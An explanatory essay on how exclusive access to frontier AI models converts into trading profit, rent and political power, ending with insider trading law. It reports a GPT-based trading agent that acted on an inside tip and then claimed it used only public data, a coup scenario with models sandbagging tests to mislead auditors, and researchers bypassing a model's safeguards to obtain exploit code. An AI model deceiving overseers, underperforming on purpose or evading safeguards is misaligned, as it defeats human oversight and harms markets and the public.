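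By contrast, Xiumin Martin, an accounting researcher at Washington University, found that ChatGPT appears to narrow the information gap between institutions and some retail investors, according to WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025). Both results could be true if ChatGPT helps individuals who previously had no analyst, while large funds gain more by connecting it to their own data and systems.

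The advantage may also be temporary. A study by Chen, Sialm and Xu, summarised in NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), classified 7,896 US hedge funds by whether their strategy descriptions mentioned AI techniques. Funds driven by AI beat the others by about half a percentage point a month before 2017, but afterwards they had no measurable lead, even if they had adopted AI early. This does not necessarily contradict the hedge fund study discussed above, since most of these funds apply machine learning to broad market movements and do not read earnings calls. But it suggests that an advantage disappears as similar tools spread. If so, a holder who gets a new restricted model every few months could keep renewing the advantage.

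### Finding flaws, inventions and proofs first

In this channel, the holder has the model search for something valuable that nobody else has found, then secures it before others catch up. A holder that finds software flaws can fix its own systems, sell protection to others or collect a bounty. One flaw that Mythos Preview found had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years, according to Nolan. Project Glasswing does the public little harm, because partners are supposed to use the model defensively and share what they learn with the industry. The main losers are outside companies that stay exposed until a fix reaches them, and security researchers who would otherwise have been paid for finding the same flaws. If a holder kept the flaws secret and exploited them, everyone who runs the software would lose.

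With inventions, a small lead can produce a much larger private gain. Suppose two drug companies are looking for the same molecule. The company with a restricted model finds it in March, and the other would have found it in June. Patients get the drug three months earlier, which may be worth a lot, but the first company gets a patent that lets it exclude others for 20 years from filing. The patent does not end when the public gets the same model. The rival loses its investment even though its research was nearly as good.

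Proofs bring in less money than drug patents, since nobody can patent a theorem. The first person to publish gets the credit, which can help them win jobs and funding. Mathematicians working on the same problem without the model may lose years of work. However, a proof about cryptography or an optimisation method could have immediate commercial uses, and a company could keep such a result secret.

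### Competing with one's own customers

Many companies sell applications that send their users' requests to an AI lab's model. The lab can see which kinds of application sell, build a competing one on a model that those companies do not have yet, and win over their users before releasing that model. The application developers lose income, and their investors lose money. Users may well benefit at first from getting a better product sooner, but they could end up paying more if the independent developers go out of business.

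In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) cite an estimate that application developers paid over $37 billion for access to models in 2025, three times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic sells these developers access to Claude and also sells its own programming tool, Claude Code. In mid-2025 it cut off Windsurf, a rival programming tool, after reports that OpenAI might buy the company. Ramzanali and Wheeler consider this an abuse of control over essential infrastructure and call for neutrality rules. The case shows how much such companies depend on model providers, but it does not show that Anthropic profited from an unreleased model, because Windsurf lost access to models that others could still buy.

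The security industry may be a better example. CrowdStrike was a launch partner for Mythos Preview, so it had the model before most of its competitors. Yet its shares had fallen on news of both Claude Code Security and Mythos. So a company can gain from early access to a model and still be worse off than if the model did not exist.

### Charging for exclusivity

A lab that does not want to trade or compete can sell its advantage to someone who does. In Kyle's example, a single trader would pay up to $2 million for the information, while ten traders would pay at most $1.15 million in total. A seller that only wanted revenue would therefore choose one buyer and promise to exclude everyone else. This would hurt the buyer's rivals and, in a securities market, the ordinary traders on the other side of the buyer's trades. The satellite data vendors were less restrictive, privately negotiating prices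 based on how much each customer could see and how soon.

There is little evidence that AI labs sell early access. Approved users of Mythos 5.2 pay nothing extra per token for it. But payment can take other forms, such as investment or cheap computing power. Taboga notes that Anthropic's investors include Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, while OpenAI's include Amazon and Microsoft. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were all launch partners for Mythos Preview. This doesn't show that they bought their places, because they run much of the world's critical software and Anthropic would have had good reason to choose them anyway. Still, anyone judging an access arrangement should look at the whole relationship between the companies, not just the list price.

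### Data, capital and infrastructure

Some investors doubt that a better model is worth much by itself. In Hedgeweek's *No, AI isn't lowering the barrier to entry for quant hedge funds*, Amadeo Alentorn of Jupiter Asset Management says that his team has collected live data for 20 years and owns records of trading costs that no newcomer could buy. The team pays for its systems out of a $30 billion business. Chris Taylor, a researcher at a trading firm in London, says that AI agents are bad at coming up with new ideas and that strategies developed with AI often look much better in historical tests than in live trading. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, similarly suggests that telling real patterns from false ones may now be the scarce skill, because AI has made patterns so easy to find.

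Taboga extends the argument to the AI industry, where customers usually buy a service rather than a bare model, and companies keep them through bundled products, switching costs and contracts they trust. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was near the frontier, but the company had to pause new subscriptions because it could not meet demand. Alibaba and Tencent, which have large businesses around their own models, lost only 0.7% and 1.3% of their value, while Zhipu AI lost a third.

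This is a good reason not to equate a model's lead with profit, but Alentorn works for an incumbent whose advantages he is describing, and traders who use the tools on sale cannot know how good the unreleased ones are. The argument also makes it more important who gets a restricted model. If profit requires data and capital as well as a good model, a small firm would gain little from early access, while a large bank that already has the data and capital could gain a great deal. The finding that only large, established hedge funds profited from ChatGPT supports this. Access that looks harmless when a lab gives it to a university might be very profitable for a trading firm.

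### Telling reward from rent

People most often defend all this income as the ordinary reward of innovation, without which investors would not pay for frontier models. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz made a similar argument about finance in 1980, that nobody would pay to collect information if prices already reflected all of it. Katona and colleagues apply this to the satellite data, where theory predicts that buyers earn a competitive return that matches the cost of buying and processing the images.

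Income is rent rather than reward if the holder would have done the work without it and it comes from shutting out people willing to pay the same costs. To apply this to Kyle's numbers, suppose that obtaining and using a model costs each trader $50,000 per round, and that anyone may pay. With 17 traders, each earns about $54,000, slightly more than the cost. An eighteenth would push each trader's earnings slightly below $50,000, so no more enter. Nearly all the income is a reward for the work of analysis. If the lab admits only five traders, each earns about $298,000 for the same $50,000 cost. The other $248,000 is rent, because a trader would have done the work without it and it exists only because the lab turned the others away.

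If only one in four AI projects succeeds, and all cost the same, the successful one must earn four times its cost for an investor to break even on all four. The test should therefore use the return that investors expected when they put in the money, not the return of the project that succeeded. Otherwise, it would treat every success as rent and discourage further investment.

By this test, an employee's profit from shorting security companies before a leak is rent, like the drug company executive's, since nobody built Mythos to make that trade possible. A fund that earns more by combining a public model with its own data is earning a reward. So is a lab whose application wins because it is better designed, but any income the lab earns because competitors must wait three months for the same model is probably rent, unless it needed that head start to justify training the model. Patents are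 harder to judge, because the invention is useful but the exclusive right may last far longer than the holder's three-month lead.

Anthropic sells Mythos 5.2 at the same price as a public model, so it apparently does not need to charge extra for exclusivity to make the model worth offering. The money a partner earns because its competitors cannot get Mythos is therefore mostly rent, even if Anthropic has a good safety reason for keeping those competitors out.

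## How early access turns into political power

A trader who earns $2 million with a restricted model still has to find something new for her next trade, and the stock exchange and the financial regulator are as strong as before. Political power can differ on both counts. A lab can use its best model to build a better one and so extend its lead. With a large enough lead, it may also overcome the regulators, rivals, auditors and employees who would otherwise restrain it. A government can tax a company's profit or order the company to give it back, but only while the government is stronger than the company.

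The evidence that early access leads to political power is weaker than the evidence that it leads to profit. No AI lab has seized political power, so arguments about labs rest mostly on scenarios. The state's role is better documented, because in June 2026 the US government claimed early access to restricted models and then cut off access to two of them.

### The internal feedback loop

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) describes how a lead could grow inside a lab. The lab finishes a model that is good at AI research and gives it to its own staff first. The model writes code, runs experiments and suggests training methods, which helps the lab build a better model sooner. The better model then takes over these tasks, and the next round goes faster. With each round, people do less of the work and understand less of it.

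Stix and colleagues give a worked example about algorithmic efficiency, or how little computing power a lab needs for a given result. If efficiency starts at E₀ and grows by a factor of k each year, it is E₀kᵗ after t years. They take 3 as the normal value of k and assume that a restricted model raises it to 9. The lab then makes a normal year's progress in six months, because 9ᵗ = 3 when t = ½. This doubles the rate of progress, although they call it a tripling. To triple the rate, k would have to be 27, which would cut the time to four months.

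Suppose a rival starts at the same level but has no such model. The lab would be three times as efficient as the rival after one year and nine times as efficient after two. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, which is about the size of this effect, though the estimate measures capabilities in general.

The example keeps k at 9, so the lab is faster than before but does not keep accelerating. To keep accelerating, its research speed has to grow faster than the amount of research each new generation needs. Suppose the first new generation takes six months, and each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast. If each generation also needs 1.2 times as much research as the one before, the next two take 4.8 and 3.8 months. If each needs twice as much, the next two take 8 and 10.7 months, even though the lab uses its best model at every step. Stix and colleagues consider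 runaway progress plausible, but people who expect research to get harder quickly can accept every step of the loop and still expect progress to slow down.

A lab also keeps this advantage to itself only if rivals cannot use an equally good model for the same work. Selling the model would normally let them, but a lab can sell a model and reserve this one use for itself. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic originally made Fable 5 give weaker answers to requests about frontier AI development without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this only in a paragraph of a 319-page document. After protests, it apologised and made the safeguard visible, but did not drop it.

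Anthropic imposed the restriction because it did not want to speed up the developers most willing to break its terms. Jeremy Howard, head of the non-profit research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was still using its top model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power. Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic, but those few requests may be the ones that matter most for the loop.

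According to Stix and colleagues, the usual checks might not work against a company in this position. Outsiders who track chips and electricity would not notice improvements in software, because these need no new data centres. Regulators would move more slowly than the company, and unions would have little leverage over a firm with few human workers. Labs might also release less, because every customer could be a competitor, and outsiders would then lose their main way to learn what the models can do. Power could also shift unintentionally if government agencies came to depend on one company's models for intelligence analysis or cyber operations.

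### From exclusive access to a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the think tank Forethought, considers the worst case. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. A leader with sufficiently capable AI systems would need far fewer of them. The report covers several ways this could lead to a coup, and the one closest to tiered access is a small group having sole use of the best models.

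In this scenario, the number of frontier developers first falls because training gets too expensive for most of them, one developer automates its research and pulls away, or a government merges the leading projects. The leader can then prolong its lead by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging their training runs. The report cites Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that the first four months after AI research becomes fully automatic will bring three years' worth of progress. At that pace, a rival four months behind would trail the leader by as much as GPT-2 trailed ChatGPT.

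Access then narrows inside the leading project. Researchers currently need the best models for their work, but if AI does the research, the company can shut the researchers out. A chief executive could demand unmonitored access by citing productivity, and a head of state by citing national security. Either could use the models to hack the army's autonomous weapons, or to design new ones without any engineers who might raise the alarm. Either could also take a more conventional route and use the models for propaganda and to find weak points in the constitution.

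Outside audits would fail before any of this happened. If a project is far enough ahead, nobody outside it has the expertise to audit its systems. Its leaders could also instruct a model to do badly on tests, so that outsiders underestimate it.

All this requires AI that outperforms the best human experts at things like weapons design and strategy. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would want to stage a coup. They also give reasons why the number of developers might grow, though they consider these weaker than the reasons for concentration. In their data, four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty have done so since. Thieves might also copy a leading model, and the computing power needed to match a given level of performance falls by two thirds each year. So far, Anthropic and OpenAI are both holding back stronger models,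 so the current situation is closer to a rivalry than to control by a single project.

A lead could matter politically long before it made a coup possible. A lab whose internal model is better than anything its regulator has could use it to draft better legal arguments, find gaps in a proposed rule and work out which claims about its models nobody can check. Such uses are probably much more likely than hacking an army.

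### The state as holder and gatekeeper

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. Section 3 requires officials to set up a classified process for testing how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs electronic espionage and protects government systems, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials must also design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government such a model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The government helps choose those partners.

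The 30 days therefore give the government a lead over the partners, who in turn get access before the public. Someone looking for software flaws can do a lot in that time. The order calls for rules on how the government may use the models but does not set them. Before the order was written, Anton Leicht pointed out in his essay *Cut Off* that an intelligence agency might want to exploit the flaws a new model could find before anybody fixed them. The order also tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

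Commentators disagree about whether the scheme is voluntary. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls it voluntary in form but stresses the institutions it creates, while Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the resulting system as de facto licensing. The White House order uses the word "voluntary", and section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance. But this limits only what officials can do under section 3, not the government's other powers. The order also creates no right to sue, so a company left off the partner list cannot use it to challenge the decision.

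Ten days later, on June 12, the government used another of its powers when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Anthropic could not immediately and reliably check customers' nationality, so it cut off every customer.

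Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the cutoff to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic is an interested party, but if its account is correct, the government cut off a product used worldwide over something that models already on sale could do.

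On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also rejects more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to major new models, computing power for testing, and threat reports before publication. Some of this continued earlier cooperation. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick described the two weeks of work as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, a much broader aim than fixing a security flaw.

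The episode is partly reassuring for anyone worried about the labs, since a government stopped the distribution of a frontier model three days after its release. But the government acted on a report by outside researchers at Amazon, who could not have tested Fable 5 if Anthropic had kept it for its own staff.

It also showed how much discretion officials have. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted a codified process instead of case-by-case decisions. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the government finished its framework in August but had not published it by September. In October, Conner was still asking which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments. Meanwhile, a senior NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, *NSA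 wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026).

### Countries without access

In June, America's allies learned that they could lose access to a frontier model overnight. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, argues in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that this will push other countries to develop their own models or rely on open-weight ones. The European Commission has announced a package on technological sovereignty, and British defence companies plan a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, a Chinese open-weight family. RUSI doubts that such projects will bring real independence, but American restrictions could still increase China's influence.

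RUSI does not object to governments testing models. The European Union's AI Office can also test them, but its legal powers are published, whereas the American threshold is secret. RUSI also worries that labs have good reason to offer access they could formally refuse, because each negotiates separately with Washington and being a trusted partner helps it win government contracts.

Leicht expects access to become scarce even without a deliberate cut-off. Ordinary software costs almost nothing to supply to one more country, but a frontier model needs scarce chips for every answer, so a new foreign customer may displace an American one. Washington could also use access as leverage in unrelated trade disputes. Leicht fears that countries with the best AI will be much richer and safer than those without it. As one remedy, he suggests that allies offer American companies cheap energy for data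 centres in return for guaranteed access.

Leicht predicted that new models would go first to US security agencies, then to trusted American firms, and only months later to everyone else. The June order made something like the first two steps official policy. But the long wait for everyone else has not become the rule. Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide after less than three weeks, and both labs have since put stronger models on sale.

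### Why the advantage might fade

*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), an essay in the *Minnesota Law Review*'s online companion, makes the best-developed case against lasting concentration. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman had argued that AI looks like one, because training a model is expensive but using it to answer a question is cheap. More users also bring more data, which improves the model and attracts still more users.

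Goldstein and Salib reply that training costs are small compared with the market. They use rough figures of $1 billion to train a model and $5 billion to run it, against more than $10 billion in revenue. Followers can also get close to the frontier for much less. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train. Less than two years later, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3, a better model, for just over $5 million. By their account, models about as good as the leader's appear roughly six months later, often for free.

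Prices have also fallen. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for o3 and $1.25 for its more capable successor, GPT-5. Being first did not protect Google, which in 2017 had the key invention behind today's language models, plenty of money and huge data centres, yet fell behind OpenAI and Anthropic. User data from a large customer base helps AI labs less than it helped social media companies, because labs now improve models mainly by having them practise on hard problems with checkable answers.

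Competition restrains political power too. A government with several suppliers can drop one that makes demands, and rival labs have the skill to audit each other. Open-weight models also protect users against the state, because an export directive can't delete copies they have already downloaded. But some of these restraints work only if labs release their models.

| Restraint | Does it need frontier models to be released? |
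| --- | --- |
| Falling prices | Yes. Nobody can buy a model that is not for sale. |
| Competition for customers | Yes. It stops working if a lab values its lead more than its sales. |
| Open-weight models | Partly. Their developers can use published research and cheaper training, but some also train on the answers of frontier models. |
| Cheaper training | No, but it helps less if the leader is speeding up. |
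| Rival labs of similar strength | No. They can check each other even if neither sells its best model. |

Of these, falling prices do the least to close an access gap. Leicht notes that next year's low price will be for this year's model, which does not help a bank whose attackers have the newest one. The six-month estimate is also limited, since it measures only how far followers are behind released models.

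The argument about user data may even support secrecy, because if labs no longer need customers' data to improve their models, they lose less by keeping a model to themselves. Goldstein and Salib imagine AI companies in 2045 that have profit margins of only 1% but are still "immensely powerful". Their essay is therefore a stronger answer to fears about monopoly profits than to fears about political power. The best answer to fears about political power is the continued existence of several labs of similar strength, which does not depend on labs releasing their models.

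### Signs that an advantage is compounding

Anthropic's internal lead over its own public models grew between August and November. A compounding advantage could explain this, but so could an ordinary delay before release, since the lead shrinks again whenever the lab releases a new model. The evidence for compounding would be stronger if equally large improvements inside the lab came at ever shorter intervals over several generations while competitors kept their old pace.

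Catch-up times are easier to observe. If rivals that used to match a leading model in three months start to need six or nine, the leader is pulling away. If they still need only three, the advantage is probably fading as usual. But the same lag is a larger gap in capability when progress is faster, so observers should record the lead in capability as well as in months.

If a lab turned away paying customers to free up chips for its own research, that would suggest it values the feedback loop more than revenue. Blocking outsiders from using a model for AI development while its own staff do so is a weaker sign, because the lab may have a safety reason and Anthropic already does this.

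It would also be worrying if checks on the holder weakened. For example, fewer of a lab's employees might be able to use its best model, outside evaluators might no longer be able to test the models that staff were using, or a government agency might be unable to switch to another supplier without losing an important capability. For the state, it matters whether it publishes its criteria, whether companies can appeal against exclusion, and what agencies do with a model after testing. The government's advantage would also be growing if the 30 days became 90, or if an agency used a model in its own operations while telling the developer to delay the release.

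## What insider trading law forbids and whether the ban helps

Insider trading law covers only some of the advantages described so far. It may stop an AI lab's employee from betting on share prices before a model comes out, but it generally lets a fund analyse public documents with a better model than anyone else has. Under American law, the legality of a trade depends on whether the trader deceived someone they owed loyalty to, while under European law it depends mainly on what the trader knew. A large gain or an uninformed counterparty is not enough to make a trade illegal under either.

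### What the US government has to prove

Most insider trading cases rest on Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which forbids deceptive devices in connection with the purchase or sale of securities but doesn't define insider trading. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, issued Rule 10b-5 under that section in 1942, and the rule doesn't mention insiders. The SEC and the courts have since defined the offence case by case.

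According to Bullard's *Insider Trading in a Mannean Marketplace* (2016), insider trading requires that the defendant traded on material nonpublic information in breach of a duty and did so with a guilty state of mind. For a criminal conviction, the violation must be wilful.

News of an uncertain event can be material, depending on how likely the event is and how much it would matter. If a takeover would add $20 to a $50 share but has a one in four chance of happening, knowing about it is worth about $5 a share, and most investors would want to know. Information stays nonpublic until investors at large have had access to it and a chance to act on it, so telling only the person on the other side of the trade does not make it public.

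### From equal access to breach of duty

The duty goes back to *Cady, Roberts & Co.*, a 1961 SEC decision. A company director who also worked for a brokerage firm had passed undisclosed news about the company to a broker at the firm, who sold the company's shares before the news became public. The SEC held that an insider must either make such information public or not trade on it, which lawyers call the duty to disclose or abstain. Employees rarely have the right to publish their employer's secrets, so in practice they have to abstain.

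*SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1968, gave this duty its widest scope. The mining company had found a rich body of ore in Ontario, and several of its officers and employees bought shares before it announced the discovery. The court reasoned that investors on a stock exchange may justifiably expect "relatively equal access to material information". On that view, anyone with inside information must either publish it or refrain from trading the company's shares, even if they don't work there.

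The Supreme Court rejected this idea in *Chiarella v. United States* (1980). Vincent Chiarella worked for a New York printer that prepared documents for takeover bids. The bidders had disguised the companies' names, but Chiarella worked out the targets of five planned takeovers from other details, bought their shares, and made just over $30,000 in 14 months. The trial judge in effect told the jury that he owed a duty to everyone in the market, and it convicted him. The Supreme Court majority overturned the conviction, holding that silence is fraud only if there is a duty to speak, and that such a duty comes from a relationship of trust, not merely from having the information. Chiarella was a stranger to the people who sold him the shares. The majority also noted that Congress lets a bidder buy up to 5% of its target's shares before revealing its plans, which would make little sense if everyone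 had to have the same information.

Two of the dissents matter for the later debate. Chief Justice Burger accepted that businesspeople may usually keep quiet about what they have learned through skill and hard work, but thought this freedom should not protect someone who had in effect stolen the information. Justice Blackmun would have upheld Chiarella's conviction even if the bidders had approved of his trading. He objected to exploiting a "structural informational advantage", meaning access to confidential information that others could not legally get however hard they tried. A diligent investor could still profit from knowing more, so his view did not require everyone to have the same information.

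Three years later, the Court had to decide when someone who receives a tip may use it. A former officer of the insurance group Equity Funding told Raymond Dirks, a securities analyst, that the company had vastly overstated its assets. Dirks investigated, urged the *Wall Street Journal* to publish the story, and discussed his findings with clients. Five investment advisers sold holdings worth more than $16 million, and the share price fell from $26 to less than $15 in two weeks. The fraud was real, but the SEC still censured Dirks for helping his clients trade on inside information.

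In *Dirks v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1983), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court cleared Dirks. It held that a person who receives a tip takes on the insider's duty only if the insider breached that duty by giving the tip and the recipient knows or should know this. Whether there was a breach depends largely on whether the insider benefited personally, for example by getting money or a useful favour, or by making a gift to a friend who trades. Equity Funding's employees had tipped Dirks to expose a fraud, not for personal benefit, so he had not taken on a duty from them. The test makes it hard to punish an executive who tips a favoured analyst without clearly getting anything in return, a gap that Regulation FD later addressed.

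The last major step concerned people who owe no duty to the company's shareholders. James O'Hagan was a partner in a Minneapolis law firm whose client, Grand Metropolitan of London, was planning to buy the food company Pillsbury. He did no work on the bid, but he bought 5,000 Pillsbury shares and options on another 250,000, and made more than $4.3 million after Grand Metropolitan announced the bid in October 1988. The share price had risen from just under $39 to nearly $60, so he made only about $105,000 on the shares and nearly all of his profit came from the options.

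The Supreme Court ruled in 1997 that trading of this kind is fraud. According to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, a person like O'Hagan deceives his firm and its client by pretending loyalty while secretly using their information for himself. Under this misappropriation theory, the trader has a duty to the source of the information, not to the other side of the trade. An odd consequence, as the government's lawyer told the Court at oral argument, is that O'Hagan would not have breached the securities laws if he had told the firm and its client of his plan beforehand. The SEC Historical Society's *Fair To All People* recounts that Chief Justice Rehnquist questioned what connected the deception with the trades, since O'Hagan had not deceived anyone who sold him Pillsbury shares.

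For takeovers, the SEC had already adopted Rule 14e-3, which forbids trading on confidential information from either side about a bid, even if the trader owes nobody a duty. The Court upheld this rule as it applied to O'Hagan. So the United States has something close to an equal access rule, but only for news about takeovers.

### The European rule

The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, is based on the principle of equal access to information. It defines inside information as precise, non-public information about a company or its securities that would be likely to move the price of those securities significantly if published. Article 8 prohibits people from using such information if they got it as directors, as shareholders, through their work or through crime. The ban also covers anyone else who knows, or ought to know, that it is inside information.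 Article 17 requires companies to publish inside information as soon as possible, although they may delay under strict conditions.

Applied to some simple cases, the two systems would probably give these results:

| Who trades | United States | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An executive who buys her own company's shares before good news | Illegal, because she owes its shareholders a duty | Illegal |
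| A printer who works out a takeover target from a client's documents | Illegal, because he deceives his employer and its client, and under Rule 14e-3 | Illegal |
| An employee who openly tells his employer that he will buy a supplier's shares before it announces a big order | Probably no breach of Rule 10b-5, though he may lose his job | Illegal |
| A stranger who happens to overhear two directors | Usually legal | Illegal if he knows or ought to know what he has heard |
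| An analyst who works out the news from public facts | Legal | Normally legal |

The last row shows the limits of the European rule. According to the Regulation's preamble, research based on public data is not in itself inside information. The rule aims at equal access to facts, even though some people may be much better equipped to interpret them. Some scholars think equal access is no longer enough. *Artificial Intelligence and EU Insider Regulation* (Poelzig and Dittrich, 2025) discusses warnings of "structural insider trading", in which algorithms process large volumes of data so much faster and more thoroughly than people that their owners might have the equivalent of an insider's advantage. Its example is High-Flyer, the investment fund behind DeepSeek, which has made considerable profits by using AI to find signals in market noise.

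A rule about what the trader knows is also harder to apply if the trader is a machine. Poelzig and Dittrich describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers told a GPT-based AI system to trade shares profitably without using inside information. When it received a tip about a takeover, it bought shares in the target and afterwards reported that it had used only public data. It isn't clear whether its owner would have "used" the tip in the legal sense. Poelzig and Dittrich explore a "compliance by design" defence for people who build such systems to obey the rules.

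### Fairness, property and honest effort

The most common justification for these bans is fairness. Congress wrote in 1975 that investors should deal without "undue preferences or advantages", but this leaves open which advantages are undue. *Insider Trading* (Leland, 1992), an economic analysis of the ban, set fairness aside because it had no commonly accepted definition. Critics had pointed out that every trade between people with different knowledge is unfair in some sense.

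It is also hard to say whom the trader has treated unfairly. If the drug company executive had stayed out of the market, most of the people who sold to her would have sold to somebody else that day and missed the rise anyway. So the loss falls partly on the buyers who would otherwise have bought those shares and made the $10 gain. Fairness may be a good reason to object to what she did, but by itself it isn't a good measure of the harm.

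Blackmun's version, which requires equal access but not equal knowledge, is more workable. But access comes in degrees. Anyone could legally have bought the satellite images of car parks, but the price effectively excluded individual investors, while large funds could afford it as a business expense.

A second justification for the ban is that confidential information is property. The Supreme Court compared O'Hagan's conduct to embezzlement, since a company has the exclusive right to use its confidential information. This explains why a bidder may buy shares in its target while the printer it hires may not. But if the information is property, its owner should be able to let others trade on it. A drug company could let its executives trade on trial results as a perk, and the investors who traded with them would be no better off than if the executives had stolen the information. A ban based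 on property rights would therefore protect the company more than the public.

Victor Brudney, a legal scholar, offered a better reason to protect the public in a 1979 *Harvard Law Review* article. He objected to advantages that other investors cannot lawfully erode by their own efforts. An analyst who counts cars outside a shop has an advantage only until a competitor counts them too, but nobody outside the drug company can lawfully find out the trial result by working harder. Brudney expected that if such trading were common, some investors would leave the market, and others would waste money avoiding insiders or corruptly trying to catch up with them. The Supreme Court quoted this prediction in O'Hagan's case and added that research or skill cannot overcome the disadvantage of trading against a misappropriator.

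Brudney's argument needs limits as well. No one else can lawfully discover a bidder's secret plan, so a literal reading would stop even the bidder from buying shares before announcing the plan, and fewer companies might then look for takeover targets. The argument also leaves unclear whose efforts count. A pensioner cannot match a hedge fund's analysis, but another hedge fund can, and that competition also reduces the public's loss. A sensible test would therefore be whether any competitor willing to bear the cost could lawfully get the same advantage. Brudney's argument is easier than the other two to apply outside the stock market because it does not depend on who owned the information or whom the trader deceived.

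### The case for letting insiders trade

Henry Manne, a law professor, argued for legalising insider trading in his 1966 book *Insider Trading and the Stock Market*. He first argued that it makes prices more accurate. If the drug company's executives may buy on Monday, their purchases might lift the share price from $20 to $23 before Thursday's announcement. Someone who sells on Wednesday would then get $3 more a share, and investors would get an early sign that the company deserves more capital. Bullard summarises the expected benefit as capital moving faster to its most efficient uses.

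Manne also saw insider trading as a way to reward innovators inside large companies. Nobody can set a fair salary for an invention that does not exist yet. But if its inventor may buy shares before the company announces it, her gain depends on how much investors think it is worth. The idea is attractive, but it would also reward the wrong people. A printer who reads the announcement early can profit as much as the inventor, and anyone who learns that a drug has failed can profit by selling the shares short. A manager might even gain by holding back news until he had finished trading. Ordinary share options also reward success, but they don't pay anyone for failure.

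Dennis Carlton and Daniel Fischel argued in 1983 that each company could decide by contract with its managers whether they may trade on inside information. If the right to trade is worth more to the managers than it costs the shareholders, the company should allow it and pay lower salaries. Otherwise, the company should forbid it, and investors will pay more for its shares. On this view, a general ban only constrains companies that would have allowed such trading.

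The argument works best if each company bears all the harm from its own choice, which is doubtful. If investors cannot tell which companies' insiders are trading, they will distrust every share, including those of companies with strict rules. A company would also have trouble enforcing such a contract, because managers can trade anonymously or through friends. A public regulator can demand records from every broker in the market.

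A more general reply is that adverse selection harms ordinary traders, who pay for the market maker's precautions against insiders. The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics notes that this was a particular problem for stock exchange specialists, who had to deal with anybody who wanted to trade. *Informed Trading and Its Regulation* (Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg, 2021) argues that all informed trading involves the same trade-off, whether the advantage comes from clever analysis, news that has just come out, or information from inside a company. It makes prices more accurate, which helps investors direct capital, but it also makes markets less liquid, meaning that it costs more to buy or sell.

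However, the balance between benefit and harm probably differs a good deal between the executive and the analyst. The executive's purchases make the price more accurate for three days at most, because the company will announce the result on Thursday anyway. An analyst who discovers something that no company was going to announce may make the price more accurate for months. That is a reason to treat them differently, even if the people who trade with them lose equally.

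*Insider Trading and the Efficiency of Stock Prices* (Fishman and Hagerty, 1992) showed that insider trading can make prices less accurate, because outside analysts who expect to lose to insiders have less reason to collect information. The market then relies on one well-informed trader instead of several competing ones. Prices in Kyle's model are much more accurate with ten informed traders than with one, so replacing ten competent analysts with one insider could make prices less accurate.

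### Who gains and loses in Leland's model

Leland built a model to work out who gains and who loses, and by how much, when a country allows insider trading. In the model, insiders know exactly what a share will be worth, while outside investors can partly guess it from today's price. A third group trades for reasons unrelated to the share's value, such as needing cash. Unlike Kyle's model, this one includes companies that invest more when their share price is high. A company issues Q shares whatever the price, plus z more for each dollar of the share price p₀, for a total of Q + zp₀.

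As in Kyle's example, the insider's purchases move today's price halfway to what she knows the share is worth, and the remaining difference is her profit on each share.

When insiders trade, share prices reflect more information and are higher on average, because outside investors face less remaining risk. Companies therefore earn more from issuing shares, and investment tends to rise. But markets become less liquid, which hurts people who trade because they need cash. Outside investors always lose too, even when the lower risk leads them to buy more shares.

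Whether total welfare rises depends on z. A young drug company that pays for its trials by issuing shares will invest much more if the price goes up, so z is high and an early signal is valuable. An established retailer with no plans to raise money will invest about as much as before, so z is close to zero and insider trading tends to do more harm than good. Leland also found that the loss of welfare is likely to be greater when the better-informed traders are a company's own employees than when they are outside investors.

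These results support both sides on most points, but the comparison makes insider trading look better than it should. Leland assumed that under a ban, the information would not affect prices or decisions until later. In practice, the company can often publish the news, which gives investors an accurate price at once without the loss of liquidity that insider trading causes. Insider trading looks most useful when there is a good reason to keep information secret, such as during takeover negotiations.

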